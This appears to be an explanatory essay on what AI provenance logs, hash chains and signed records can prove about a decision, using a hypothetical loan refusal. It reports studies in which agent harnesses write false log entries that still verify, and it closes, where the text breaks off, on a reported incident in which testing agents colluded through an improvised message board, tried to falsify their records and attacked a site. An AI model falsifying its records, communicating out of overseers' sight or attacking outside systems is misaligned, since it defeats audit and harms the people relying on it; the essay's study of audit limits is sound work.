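# What provenance logs can and cannot show about whether an AI decision was sound

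## What does a provenance log record, and what makes a decision sound?

A provenance log records, in time order, which version of an AI system ran, what inputs a decision used, which steps the system took, what it produced and who approved the result. Organisations keep such logs so that someone can later link a decision to the system, data and people that produced it, which engineers and regulators call traceability. The soundness of a decision covers whether it was correct, whether the method behind it suits the purpose, whether it was reasonable given what the decision-maker knew, and whether the rules permitted it. A complete log can help a great deal in assessing some of these and hardly at all in assessing others.

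### A refused loan and its log entry

Consider a hypothetical lender that screens applications with a large language model, the kind of AI system that reads and writes text. An applicant asks for $18,000 over five years. She earns $4,000 a month before tax and already pays $1,450 a month on other debts, and the new loan would add $390. The model recommends refusal. A loan officer approves the refusal about four minutes later. The lender's log entry might look like this:

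| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | credit-screen 4.2 |
| Instructions | Screening prompt, version 31: assess the application against the lending policy; recommend approve, refuse or refer; give a reason |
| Applicant file | File 20817: application form, two payslips, credit bureau report |
| Retrieved policy text | Lending policy, version 12, section 7: refuse if total debt payments exceed 40% of gross income, unless the applicant offers security |
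| Output | Refuse |
| Stated reason | Debt payments would reach 46% of gross income, above the 40% limit; no security offered |
| Officer | Employee 0446, approved the refusal |
| Times | File opened 10:02:11; recommendation 10:02:19; approval 10:06:40 |

The arithmetic in the stated reason is correct, because $1,450 plus $390 is $1,840, which is 46% of $4,000. A careful lender would also store a content hash for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

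The entry needs the instructions and the policy text as well as the model's name because the model is only one part of the system. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) lists seven things on which the behaviour of such a system depends: source code, model version, instructions, retrieval configuration, tool definitions, runtime configuration and environment. The other six can change while the source code stays the same. If someone at the lender edits the prompt so that borderline cases go to "refuse" instead of "refer", the lender is running a different system under the same model name. By Azarang's list, the entry above is rather incomplete because it doesn't record the runtime settings or how the search for policy text works.

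The entry doesn't record the officer's thinking either. Employee 0446 had four minutes and twenty-one seconds, and the entry would look the same whether he spent that time on the payslips or on a break.

### The same entry in W3C's vocabulary

The standard vocabulary for provenance records is *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It has three basic types. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. An activity happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. People, organisations and running software can all be agents.

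The loan entry sorts into these types without much trouble. The applicant file, the policy text, the recommendation and the final refusal are entities; screening and review are activities; the model, the officer and the lender are agents. In W3C's notation, minus the dates, the core of the entry comes to eight lines:

```
used(screening, applicant_file, 10:02:11)
used(screening, policy_v12_s7)
wasGeneratedBy(recommendation, screening, 10:02:19)
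wasAssociatedWith(screening, model_4_2, prompt_v31)
used(review, recommendation)
wasGeneratedBy(refusal, review, 10:06:40)
wasAssociatedWith(review, officer_0446)
actedOnBehalfOf(officer_0446, lender)
```

The prompt appears in the fourth line as a plan, W3C's term for a set of steps that an agent means to follow. W3C places no requirements on what a plan contains, so a foolish prompt can be recorded as a plan just as a sensible one can. The last line expresses delegation, which means that the officer acts for the lender and the lender keeps some of the responsibility. The notation doesn't specify how much.

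The second line records that the screening used section 7 of the policy, but not whether section 7 affected the recommendation. W3C has a separate relation for that, called derivation, and illustrates the difference with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. A chain of use and production is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, and W3C leaves it to others to determine when derivation holds. So a model could receive the policy text, refuse the loan because of the applicant's neighbourhood, and leave the same eight lines in the log.

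W3C also allows a provenance record to have its own provenance. The eight lines can be grouped into an entity, which W3C calls a bundle, with its own author and date. These details matter because a reader will trust the entry differently depending on whether the lender's software wrote it at 10:06 or a manager wrote it after the applicant complained.

In a companion specification, W3C defines a "valid" provenance record as one that represents a consistent history. A record would fail this test if it showed the officer's review using the recommendation before the model had produced it. The test checks only the record's internal logic, so the record of a terrible lending decision can pass. In the rest of this discussion, "validity" instead means that a system's outputs measure or predict what people use them to measure or predict.

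### Logs, audit trails, transcripts and model cards

People use several related terms loosely, but the differences affect what an investigator can expect to find. The broadest is the plain log. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. A list of everyone who signed in to the lender's server would qualify, even though it contains nothing about any loan. A provenance log is narrower because it records the steps leading to a decision.

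In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use "audit trail" for a record that covers the whole life of the system. It links the technical history (models, data, tests, deployments) to the organisation's acts of governance (approvals, waivers and sign-offs). Their motivating example, which is close to the loan, is a bank whose mortgage assistant recommends a product that underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version was live in that channel, which prompt templates and settings applied, who approved the deployment, and whether anybody pushed through an emergency fix. In many current deployments, they write, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. For the refused loan, the audit trail would also record how credit-screen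 4.2 came to be used for screening.

A transcript records more detail. Anthropic, the AI developer, defines it for tests of AI agents as the complete record of one trial, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. For the loan, it would contain the full prompt, the search through the policy, any text the model wrote along the way and the recommendation. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment in which the agent acted. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

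A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's intended use, test results and limits. It is the same for every applicant. Ojewale and colleagues describe such documents as snapshots that summarise a system at one release and are usually compiled by hand. The card for credit-screen 4.2 might state that the developer tested the model on personal loans in one country, but it would contain nothing about file 20817.

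### From tracing data to tracing decisions

Researchers first used provenance records to identify the data and processing steps they needed to reproduce a result. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed applying the same methods to automated decisions. They define decision provenance as the use of provenance methods to expose "decision pipelines", meaning the chains of inputs to a decision or action, its nature, and the effects that follow from it, both when people design a system and when it runs.

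Singh and colleagues were mainly concerned that decisions now pass through many systems under different owners. The loan is a mild case. The credit bureau's report comes from systems that the lender does not run, and the refusal may in turn reach other lenders. They argue that an investigator who could see the whole pipeline could tell whether a bad result came from a source of invalid data, a designer's poor choice of data, or a model applied where it did not belong. They are arguing for a concept and did not test a system, and they state that provenance will not solve accountability by itself. It shows investigators where to look, but they need other methods to find out, for instance, how the developer built a model. Singh and colleagues also point out that some things cannot be captured automatically, including employees' intentions and thoughts. An organisation that wants a record of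 these, such as the officer's missing reasons, has to ask people to write them down.

Kroll's definition of traceability in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) is more demanding. It requires establishing how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. This ties the mechanical record to the goals of governance. The definition Azarang quotes from the software-engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 covers only how far somebody can link items such as requirements, parts of a system and tasks to one another, especially where one item follows from another. The loan entry does well by the ISO definition because each item in it points to another. It falls short of Kroll's because it doesn't show why the lender chose a language model for this job or what the 40% limit is meant to achieve.

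Azarang places provenance, traceability and justifiability on successive levels. Provenance concerns where a thing came from, traceability how things relate, and justifiability whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step taken. Only a test of justifiability can reject a step. A provenance record can describe a reckless decision in any amount of detail without including a judgment that the decision was unjustified.

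Azarang's version of justifiability applies to releases, when an organisation moves an AI system from testing into use. The check blocks a release if a required relation between records is missing, for example if the approval came before the test results it should be based on. At the lender, the check could stop credit-screen 4.2 from going live if its approval relied on tests of version 4.1. It could not show whether version 4.2 judges credit well, and Azarang says it does not assess whether an approver gave the matter any thought.

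### Four ways for a decision to be sound

Judged by its outcome, the refusal was right if the applicant would have failed to repay. The lender never finds out directly, because a refused loan has no repayment history. But if she borrows the same sum from a rival on the same terms and pays every instalment on time, the refusal was, in hindsight, a mistake that left both sides worse off. It may still have been a good decision. If past borrowers at 46% of income often defaulted, and nothing in her file set her apart from them, the officer had good grounds to refuse. A bad decision can also turn out well. The model might misread a payslip and refuse an applicant who is well within the limit, and she might then lose her job a month later and be unable to repay anyone.

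A decision can be sound in a second sense, if it was reasonable given the information available. In a variant of the case, the credit bureau has confused the applicant with someone of the same name, and $600 of the $1,450 in monthly payments belongs to the other person. Her true ratio is 31%, well within the policy. The refusal is wrong, but the log entry is identical to the original, and the model and the officer both acted reasonably on the information they had.

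The bureau report may have carried a different address from the payslips, in which case a ten-second comparison would have exposed the mix-up. Whether the truth was "available" then depends on how much checking an officer owes an applicant. The log records what the system consulted, but judging what it should have consulted requires a standard from outside the log.

The third question is whether the method is valid. The lender may have copied the 40% limit from an old handbook and never compared it with its own repayment records. The screening could then follow the rule perfectly even if the rule does not predict repayment. A language model may also apply a good rule unreliably. A single log entry, however detailed, cannot show whether the rule is predictive or the model is reliable, because both depend on results across many cases and the entry describes only one.

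Finally, a decision must be permitted, both by law and by the lender's own rules. A method can predict well and still be unlawful. For example, neighbourhood might predict default in the lender's data but also stand in for ethnicity, which the law in many places forbids lenders to consider. If Employee 0446 has authority only over loans up to $15,000, he was not authorised to decide this one, even if the refusal was correct and reasonable and the method excellent. A permitted decision can still be unsound in other ways, since the law allows many foolish refusals. A log is most useful for checking permission, because it records the amount and the officer, and anyone with a list of staff authorities can check whether the officer was allowed to decide a loan of that size.

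*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tested how an AI system can take the right action without the right grounds for it. Salas wrote five scenarios and 13 institutional records, including decoys such as drafts, expired waivers and policies from adjacent fields. One set-up let a model search the records and act directly. Another added a software layer that recorded which authorities and facts each decision depended on. Both chose the expected action every time, but they differed in whether they cited records that did not govern the case.

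Salas states the requirement in terms of sets. Let *G* be the records in force, authoritative and applicable, and *C* the records the system cites as governing its action. The citations are sound if every record in *C* is also in *G* (*C* ⊆ *G*). If justifying the action requires every record in *G*, the citations are complete only if *G* ⊆ *C* as well. For the loan, *G* contains version 12 of the policy. If the model had cited an unapproved draft of version 13 with the same 40% limit, the recommendation and the arithmetic would be unchanged, but the citation would be unsound.

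Salas acknowledges that better record-keeping does not correct bad judgement: if the model accepts the wrong policy as applicable, the ledger preserves that error. Salas also tested a rule meant to block any case file that lacked certain required kinds of authority. On the first batch of synthetic files from outside the setting in which the rule was written, it blocked every file, complete or incomplete. The software enforced the rule as written, but the rule did not suit those files. All of these tests are small and use invented material, so they show that correctness and proper grounds do not always go together, but not how often this happens in real organisations.

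### A sufficient record of a wrong decision

If a decision can be good or bad in several ways, so can the record of it, and it is easy to slide from praise of the record to praise of the decision. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, offers the most careful vocabulary for keeping them apart. He calls a decision record sufficient if two conditions hold. What it states about the decision must be true. And a reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to explain the decision, see the limits of what anyone may rely on it for, re-derive it (or see exactly why that is impossible), and challenge it. Behind this definition lie four properties:

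| Property | What it asks about the loan entry | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Are the required fields there, filled in and consistent with one another? | Software that reads the entry |
| Adequacy | Are the answers specific enough to explain, limit, re-derive and challenge the refusal? | A reader |
| Fidelity | Did the officer approve it, on this file and under this version of the policy, at the stated time? | Evidence from outside the entry |
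| Merits | Was the rule suitable, did the lender apply it correctly, and was the evidence enough? | A judgement of the decision itself |

Sufficiency consists of adequacy and fidelity, and does not depend on the merits of the decision. Brandes takes this separation from administrative law, which distinguishes whether an authority gave adequate reasons from whether it decided correctly.

To make adequacy concrete, Brandes derives ten questions that a record must cover. The loan entry covers the obvious ones fairly well: what was proposed and by whom, on what material, who decided, under which rule, and with what result. It leaves out why the case needed a decision at all, what the refusal does not establish (for example, that the applicant is a bad risk for a smaller loan), and what must stay true for the refusal to stand. It also leaves out whether anyone could repeat the decision and where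 she could contest it.

Brandes built synthetic case records to test what mechanical checks can catch, so his results show what is possible but give no rates for real organisations. Checking a record against his own published template, which fixes the required sections and their format, was a very weak test. It accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Stricter checks rejected that record but accepted boilerplate that would have fitted any decision.

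Brandes's only real records were 25 statements of reasons from 25 online platforms, which EU law requires to explain why they restrict a user's content. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades. Eighteen of the 25 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty", which a program that looks for blank fields would miss.

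Two further constructed records concern fidelity and merits. For the first, Brandes took a truthful record of a disputed decision about how to label an item of data and rewrote the dissenting votes as agreement. The false record read well and passed all four of his mechanical checks. Only a comparison with a log that the decider did not write would expose it. In the second, a system applied a rule about changes to a clinical trial after enrolment began, although the change came before the trial's anticipated start date. That record was truthful and complete, and it also passed every check. But a reader who applies the stated rule to the listed evidence gets a different answer from the one on file. The record is sufficient, and a reviewer can use it to discover that the decision is wrong.

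The loan example shows the limits of that benefit. If the stated reason had put the applicant's payments at 38% of income and the output had still been "refuse", anyone with the policy text could have spotted the mistake. In the version where the bureau has mixed up two people, the entry can be just as accurate about what the lender did. But recalculating from the file gives 46% every time, so unless something in the bureau's report reveals the mix-up, the error stays hidden until someone checks whether the debts are the applicant's.

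## Can a log prove which system, inputs and people were involved?

The lender's entry for file 20817 is, so far, a few rows in a database that the lender controls. If the applicant complains, an administrator can change "refuse" to "refer" in seconds. Sealing the record wouldn't prevent this, but it would make the change detectable, so engineers call sealed logs "tamper-evident" rather than tamper-proof. The technique is much older than language models, and *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of AI agents, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

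### Chaining the records

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a content hash, usually written as 64 characters. If the lender stores the payslip's hash at 10:02, anyone who later receives a payslip can hash it and check whether it is the same file.

Two files count as the same here only if their bytes are identical, because the hash is computed from the bytes. If a clerk scans the payslip again, the new file shows the same figures but has a different hash. Log records have the same problem, since two programs may write the same fields in a different order. To avoid this, *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a tamper-evident log for AI agents, writes every record in a binary format that fixes the order of fields and the form of numbers before hashing it.

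A hash stored beside its record protects very little, because the administrator can change both. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it. Ojewale and colleagues build their audit trail this way. Their open-source library computes SHA-256 over an event's contents plus the previous hash, and the first event has the fixed word "GENESIS" where the previous hash would go. Here are three records from the loan, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

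| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11, file 20817 opened | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02:19, model recommends: refuse | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 10:06:40, employee 0446 approves refusal | b940 | 2fd8 |

Suppose a manager wants to blame the officer. He changes record 2 to "refer", as if the officer had overruled a cautious recommendation from the model. An auditor recomputes the chain from the top. Record 1 gives 7c1e, which matches the table. Record 2 now gives e35a, but the table has b940, so the check fails there. The library's verifier reports the position of this first mismatch.

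A manager who understands the scheme will also replace b940 with e35a. Record 3 then has the wrong previous hash, so he corrects that too and recomputes record 3's own hash, which becomes 91c7. All three rows agree again, and an auditor who has only the table will find nothing wrong. But the manager can't change a copy of 2fd8 that someone else holds. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges that if someone has the rights to rewrite the whole table, only comparison with an outside copy exposes the change.

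The log needs the same protection against deletions at its end. If the manager removes record 3, records 1 and 2 still pass verification. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the trail, but it can do so only if the auditor knows from another source what the last hash should be. They suggest lodging hashes with outside services to strengthen the log, though in a dispute between a lender and its customer this step seems necessary.

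Who should hold the copy depends on who might disagree. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. They say two parties who have already agreed on an auditor can use a log run by a third party or a time-stamping authority, and they reserve public blockchains for parties who never agreed on anyone to trust. In tests on synthetic workloads, their own system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and split history without a false alarm. That detection rate follows from the mathematics, so the more useful result is the low overhead of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, plus $2.30 to publish the hashes for every 100,000 events.

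An outside copy also helps date the records. The times in the loan log come from the lender's own clock, and a chain establishes only the order of the records. *NovaFabric* therefore adds a trusted timestamp. An outside authority signs a hash together with the time on its own clock, which shows that the record existed by that time.

The lender may also have to delete personal data eventually. In the *aiAuthZ* design, each hash covers a fingerprint of the sensitive data instead of the data itself, so an operator can erase the data and still verify the chain. The lender could then prove for years that it refused this applicant, but nobody could recheck the 46% once the payslips were deleted.

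### One record among a million

Checking an old record against the latest hash in a chain means working through every later record. A Merkle tree avoids this. For four records, A to D, the logging system first hashes each one. It then hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two results together. The last hash, called the root, depends on all four records.

To prove that C is in the log, the lender supplies C itself, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, combines that with the joint hash, and compares the outcome with a copy of the root. That takes two supplied hashes for four records. Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree, and so one more hash to the proof:

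```
4 records          = 2^2    ->   2 hashes
8 records          = 2^3    ->   3 hashes
1,048,576 records  = 2^20   ->  20 hashes
```

Proving that one record is in a log of a million therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and the auditor doesn't have to see any other applicant's file. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared the two methods on a log of 80 million events. Proving that the log contained one randomly chosen event could take 800 MB with a chain but took 3 KB with their tree.

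Crosby and Wallach also showed how a log keeper can prove that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's records, unchanged. This matters because a dishonest lender could keep two histories and show one to the regulator and the other to the applicant. Each tree would pass verification on its own, and only comparing their roots would reveal the fraud. Crosby and Wallach consider a log that no one audits not to be tamper-evident, whatever its data structure. The web's certificate system, which browsers use to check that a site is genuine, already relies on Merkle-tree logs. Under a draft standard for that system, the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), outside parties check each issuer's log and add their own signatures.

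### Signing the root

A signer computes a digital signature from a record's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the lender signs each day's root and sends it to an auditor, the lender can't later deny having signed it. If the lender signs two different roots for the same day, the two signatures are evidence that it did.

The loan would have run for five years and a dispute could come even later, so the signatures have to remain convincing for a long time. It is now less certain that they will. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rest on different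 mathematics. NIST (2026), which issues those standards, remains confident in them and wants organisations to switch to them faster. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that a few days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several methods, including some widely used to sign software, though its guidance did not describe them as broken.

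If a signature scheme fails, a forger could write a new loan record in 2030, date it 2026 and sign it as the lender, and it would pass the same signature check as a real one. An outside copy of the 2026 root would still expose the forgery, provided the hash function was still secure.

### Names and content hashes

These safeguards protect the wording of the record. An intact chain shows that nobody has edited the name "credit-screen 4.2" since it was written in the loan entry, but it doesn't show which model file ran. Somebody at the lender has to keep that name matched to the right model, and an engineer could substitute a retrained model without changing the name. A content hash is computed from the file itself, so it would change if the file did.

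Azarang encountered the problem in an organisation whose release records had the correct hashes but the wrong release name for twelve releases in a row. The organisation had also approved a release based on fourteen evidence records in which the field identifying the tested system was empty. Its own checks detected neither problem. He also cites a study of the largest public model registry, which found that about 41% of changes to models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation.

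Hashing the weights would identify the model, but not the instructions, tools, retrieved data and settings that also went into a decision. With AI agents, these can change from one task to the next. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's software assembles its prompt for each task from an identity file, stored memories, descriptions of tools and skills, and the session history. A "skill" here is a written description of how to do something, and the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt.

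To fix this, the lender can hash each part of the bundle, hash the list of hashes, and put the result in every loan record. Some parts should differ between testing and live use, such as the label "test" or "live", so a single hash over everything would raise a false alarm at every release. Azarang therefore specifies in advance which parts must match and which may vary. But a lender that rents its model over the internet never receives the weights, so it can't hash them. It can only record the provider's name for them and rely on the provider to report any changes.

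### What delivery platforms record by default

Azarang then checked whether the tools that organisations already use would produce such a hash. He surveyed the documentation of 47 delivery platforms, which developers use to test and release software. Twenty are general-purpose and 27 handle AI models or agents. For each platform, he graded four kinds of record as present by default, available as an option, or absent. Each of the 188 combinations was graded twice. The defaults matter most to an investigator, who arrives too late to switch an option on.

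| Recorded by default | General platforms (of 20) | Model and agent platforms (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash of the packaged software or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Provenance of a build, model or agent | 0 | 11 |
| Content hash of the whole bundle | 0 | 0 |

No platform records a content hash for the whole bundle by default, though two offer a partial hash as an option. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms instead give the bundle a version number. Anthropic's platform for agents, for example, numbers each version of the combination of model, instructions, tools and skills, but the number is a counter that does not depend on the contents.

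Some platforms come close to identifying exactly which system ran. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, computes a hash over the weights, prompt template, system prompt and parameters, but not the serving configuration. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, identifies each state of a repository by its hash, but its hosted models follow the latest state unless the user pins one. Vercel, a hosting service, keeps a released application fixed but lets a team change the routing rules that determine which model answers it, so a log of releases would show no change on the day the applicant began talking to a different model.

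Azarang lists four conditions, which he calls continuities, that have to hold between testing a system and releasing it. For credit-screen 4.2 they come to this:

- Artifact continuity: the package that the lender tested is the package it released, as shown by comparing hashes and not build numbers.
- Behavioural continuity: the whole bundle is the same. Testing with prompt version 30 and going live with version 31 breaks this, even if the code is identical.
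- Evidence continuity: the test results came from this bundle. Reusing them after somebody has rebuilt the search index for policy text breaks it.
- Authority continuity: somebody entitled to approve this bundle did so, for this use, and after the evidence existed. An approval for credit cards does not cover personal loans.

On most platforms, the default records can establish the second condition only if the reader trusts the version numbers, and on many they can't establish it even then. The third condition is no easier to establish, because although evidence formats may have a field for the tested system's identity, nothing fills it in by default.

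A project can also declare a check without publishing the evidence for it. Azarang examined 30 public software repositories on GitHub, 15 of them chosen because they use attestation tools. An attestation is a signed statement that ties a released file, by its hash, to the process that built it. In five of the 15, an outsider could follow the link from start to finish. Two published files with hashes but no attestation that he could find. He could not settle the other eight, in seven cases because the release page carried only source code and he did not examine the public package registries that held the built files. The success rate is therefore five out of 15, or five out of the seven he could check. The other 15 repositories were chosen for their popularity. Their maintainers promised less, and most either delivered it or fell one step short. These were all ordinary software packages, and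 none of the 30 repositories had a record of an AI system's full bundle that he could have tested.

Azarang's paper is a single-author preprint, and he used Anthropic's Claude for both rounds of grading. The second round was blind to the first, and the two matched on only 78 of 108 grades for the model and agent platforms. On the bundle hash they matched for 43 of 47 platforms, and the blind round found no platform that records one by default. Azarang graded vendors' documentation and did not test their products. Vendors are more likely to overstate their features than to hide them, so the finding that no platform records the hash by default is fairly safe, but the 16 may be too high. In the repository study, he added the rule about source-only releases after the grading, which moved nine results to "undetermined". The survey is good evidence about vendors' documentation in mid-2026, though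 a single counterexample would overturn its main finding. The repository study is too small to support much of a conclusion about software in general.

### A signature and the person behind it

"Employee 0446" in the loan entry is also just a name that the lender's software wrote into a field. The design by Ojewale and colleagues records each approval as a separate event, including who made the decision, the rationale, what it applies to, any conditions, and references to supporting documents. An industry could require an approval event before every deployment event. The researchers' software library prompts the approver to type in the approval details, so the lender would at least have a written reason from whoever was typing.

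Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that in live systems this field should hold more than text. It should carry a signature or token that binds the approver's identity to the specific action. For the loan, the officer's key would sign a hash of the recommendation and the applicant's file. Nobody could then copy his approval to another applicant, or swap the payslips afterwards, without invalidating the signature.

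The signature proves that somebody or something used the credential issued to employee 0446 to sign exactly this material. He may have lent his access card to a colleague or written a script that signs whatever is in the queue. Even if he pressed the button himself, the signature would be equally valid whether or not he had opened the file, so it is not evidence that he reviewed it.

The credential can also hide a chain of delegation. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) describes a person who delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a second agent, which calls a tool. Existing authorisation systems typically keep only the most recent caller in such a chain. If the officer lets an AI assistant clear his queue, the log might contain only the assistant's account, not who authorised it. Tallam proposes recording the whole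 chain, with each link holding less authority than the one before. Release records can also omit people who were involved. Azarang found several platforms that record who requested a release but not who approved it, and one that overwrites the editor's name at every edit, so that only the latest editor's name remains.

### What the loan log now proves

Suppose the lender adopts all of this and hosts its own model. It chains its records, an outside auditor holds each day's signed root, every record includes a hash of the full bundle, and officers sign their approvals. The auditor can now establish that the three records existed by the end of that day, in that order, and that nobody has altered them since. Anyone who receives a copy of the prompt, the policy or the payslips can check that it is the one the log refers to. The auditor would detect the manager's change from "refuse" to "refer"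 as soon as they checked the records.

Hashes, signatures and chains cannot show whether the records were true when the software wrote them. A false entry still gets a valid hash, and signatures and chains cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out. They also cannot show whether section 7 of the policy affected the recommendation, because an audit trail shows the order of events and not their causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge.

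The credit bureau could join the scheme too. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations exchange signed references to their records, so that an auditor can verify the link between two companies without seeing either one's private data. The bureau would sign the hash of the report it sent, and the lender could then prove that it had used that report unaltered. This would not prove that the report was accurate, because the signature would be valid even if the bureau had mixed up two people.

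## How can anyone tell whether a log is complete and true?

Suppose that on the morning of the refused loan an engineer replaced version 30 of the screening prompt with version 31 but forgot to restart the service, so it kept using version 30, which it had already loaded. The logging software hashed the prompt on disk, so the entry for file 20817 records version 31. That entry is false, even though the hash is correct for version 31, the chain is intact and the auditor holds the signed root.

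Engineers use three different words for what a reader wants from a log. Integrity means that nobody has changed the stored records since the software wrote them. Completeness means that the log contains everything it should. Fidelity means that the events in the log happened as described. A log can have any of these without the others:

| What happens at the lender | Integrity | Completeness | Fidelity |
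|---|---|---|---|
| The software logs prompt version 31 while version 30 is running | Yes | Yes | No |
| An officer refuses an applicant by telephone and nobody logs it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A manager corrects the wrong version number in the old record | No | Yes | Yes |

The manager's correction makes the log more accurate, but it breaks the chain just as a fraudulent edit would. A careful lender would add the correction as a new record and leave the old one unchanged.

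### Two histories with the same log

To check a claim such as "a person approves every external email", Zhao and colleagues, in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, require four things to be specified before anyone reads the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it (with the writer of each), and the rule for reaching a verdict. "An officer approved every loan refusal in March, as version 12 of the policy requires" could pass this test, but "Our system is safe" fails because it names none of the four.

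The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action in the period broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

The lender can't earn "supported" from its own log, even with perfect hashing. Compare two possible versions of March:

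| | What happened | What the lender logged |
|---|---|---|
| History 1 | Officers approved refusals A and B | A and B, both approved |
| History 2 | Officers approved refusals A and B; the software refused C without an officer | A and B, both approved |

The claim is true in the first history and false in the second. An auditor who has only the lender's log reads the same entries in both, so any fixed rule must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so only "undecidable" is never wrong. Signing the log or lodging its latest hash with an outsider doesn't help, because the signature and the hash cover only A and B in both histories.

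Contradicting the claim is easier than supporting it. One refusal in the log is enough if a complete, independently kept list of approvals has no entry for it. The proof assumes that the lender may leave actions out of the log but never invents them. This assumption favors the lender, and without it the claim would be even harder to support. The assumption matters more for contradiction, because an invented refusal could make a true claim look false, though few lenders would have a reason to invent one.

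*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies the verdicts to a hypothetical example, in which a firm's AI agent emails documents to outsiders. Before the agent sends a document, the policy requires a person to approve a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The agent logs its own actions, an authorisation server logs permissions, and a mail gateway logs deliveries.

| Email | Evidence | Verdict |
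|---|---|---|
| First | All three records agree on recipient and attachment, and the server shows the approval | This email complied |
| Second | The agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the server's complete log has no permission | The claim about the whole month is contradicted |
| Third | The agent's log names no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration | Undecidable |
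| Fourth | The gateway delivered four emails from the agent's account; the agent's signed log has three | Undecidable |

The third email may not be a violation, because permission may have been given but not recorded. The fourth is odder, because the agent's log passes every integrity check but doesn't match the gateway's record. The agent may have sent the email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not which of these happened.

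### Valid hashes on 28 false records

The proof shows what could go wrong in principle, and *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on real software. An AI agent runs inside a program called a harness, which passes messages between the model and its tools and usually also writes the record. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain over its own record and then made it write false entries. The chain still verified in all 28 runs, 14 in which the harness left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

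They also used language models to examine the code of 16 agent frameworks and see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None did. Models from two vendors agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, and one of them gave the remaining framework partial credit.

Some records had gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. It rejects any reply that contains several and prompts the model to retry with one, but it records neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. With one vendor's model, this or a similar rejection left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues found only 33 of 365 unaltered records that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent, but those 33 looked as orderly as the rest.

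Perhaps an experienced reader would still sense that something was off. To test this, the researchers made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether each copy had been altered:

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

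Gemini's 85% is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini also flagged two in five of the clean records as altered. The researchers had revised their method of making changes until a strong model could not pick out the altered copy when shown both side by side, so clumsier tampering would probably be easier to catch. A record can still be very useful to a reader who cannot tell whether it is true. With the records, the same three models named the software fault that the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs, against 17% or less when they saw only the final code.

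### The records of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 investigators had to rely on records that the agents under investigation had tried to falsify. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

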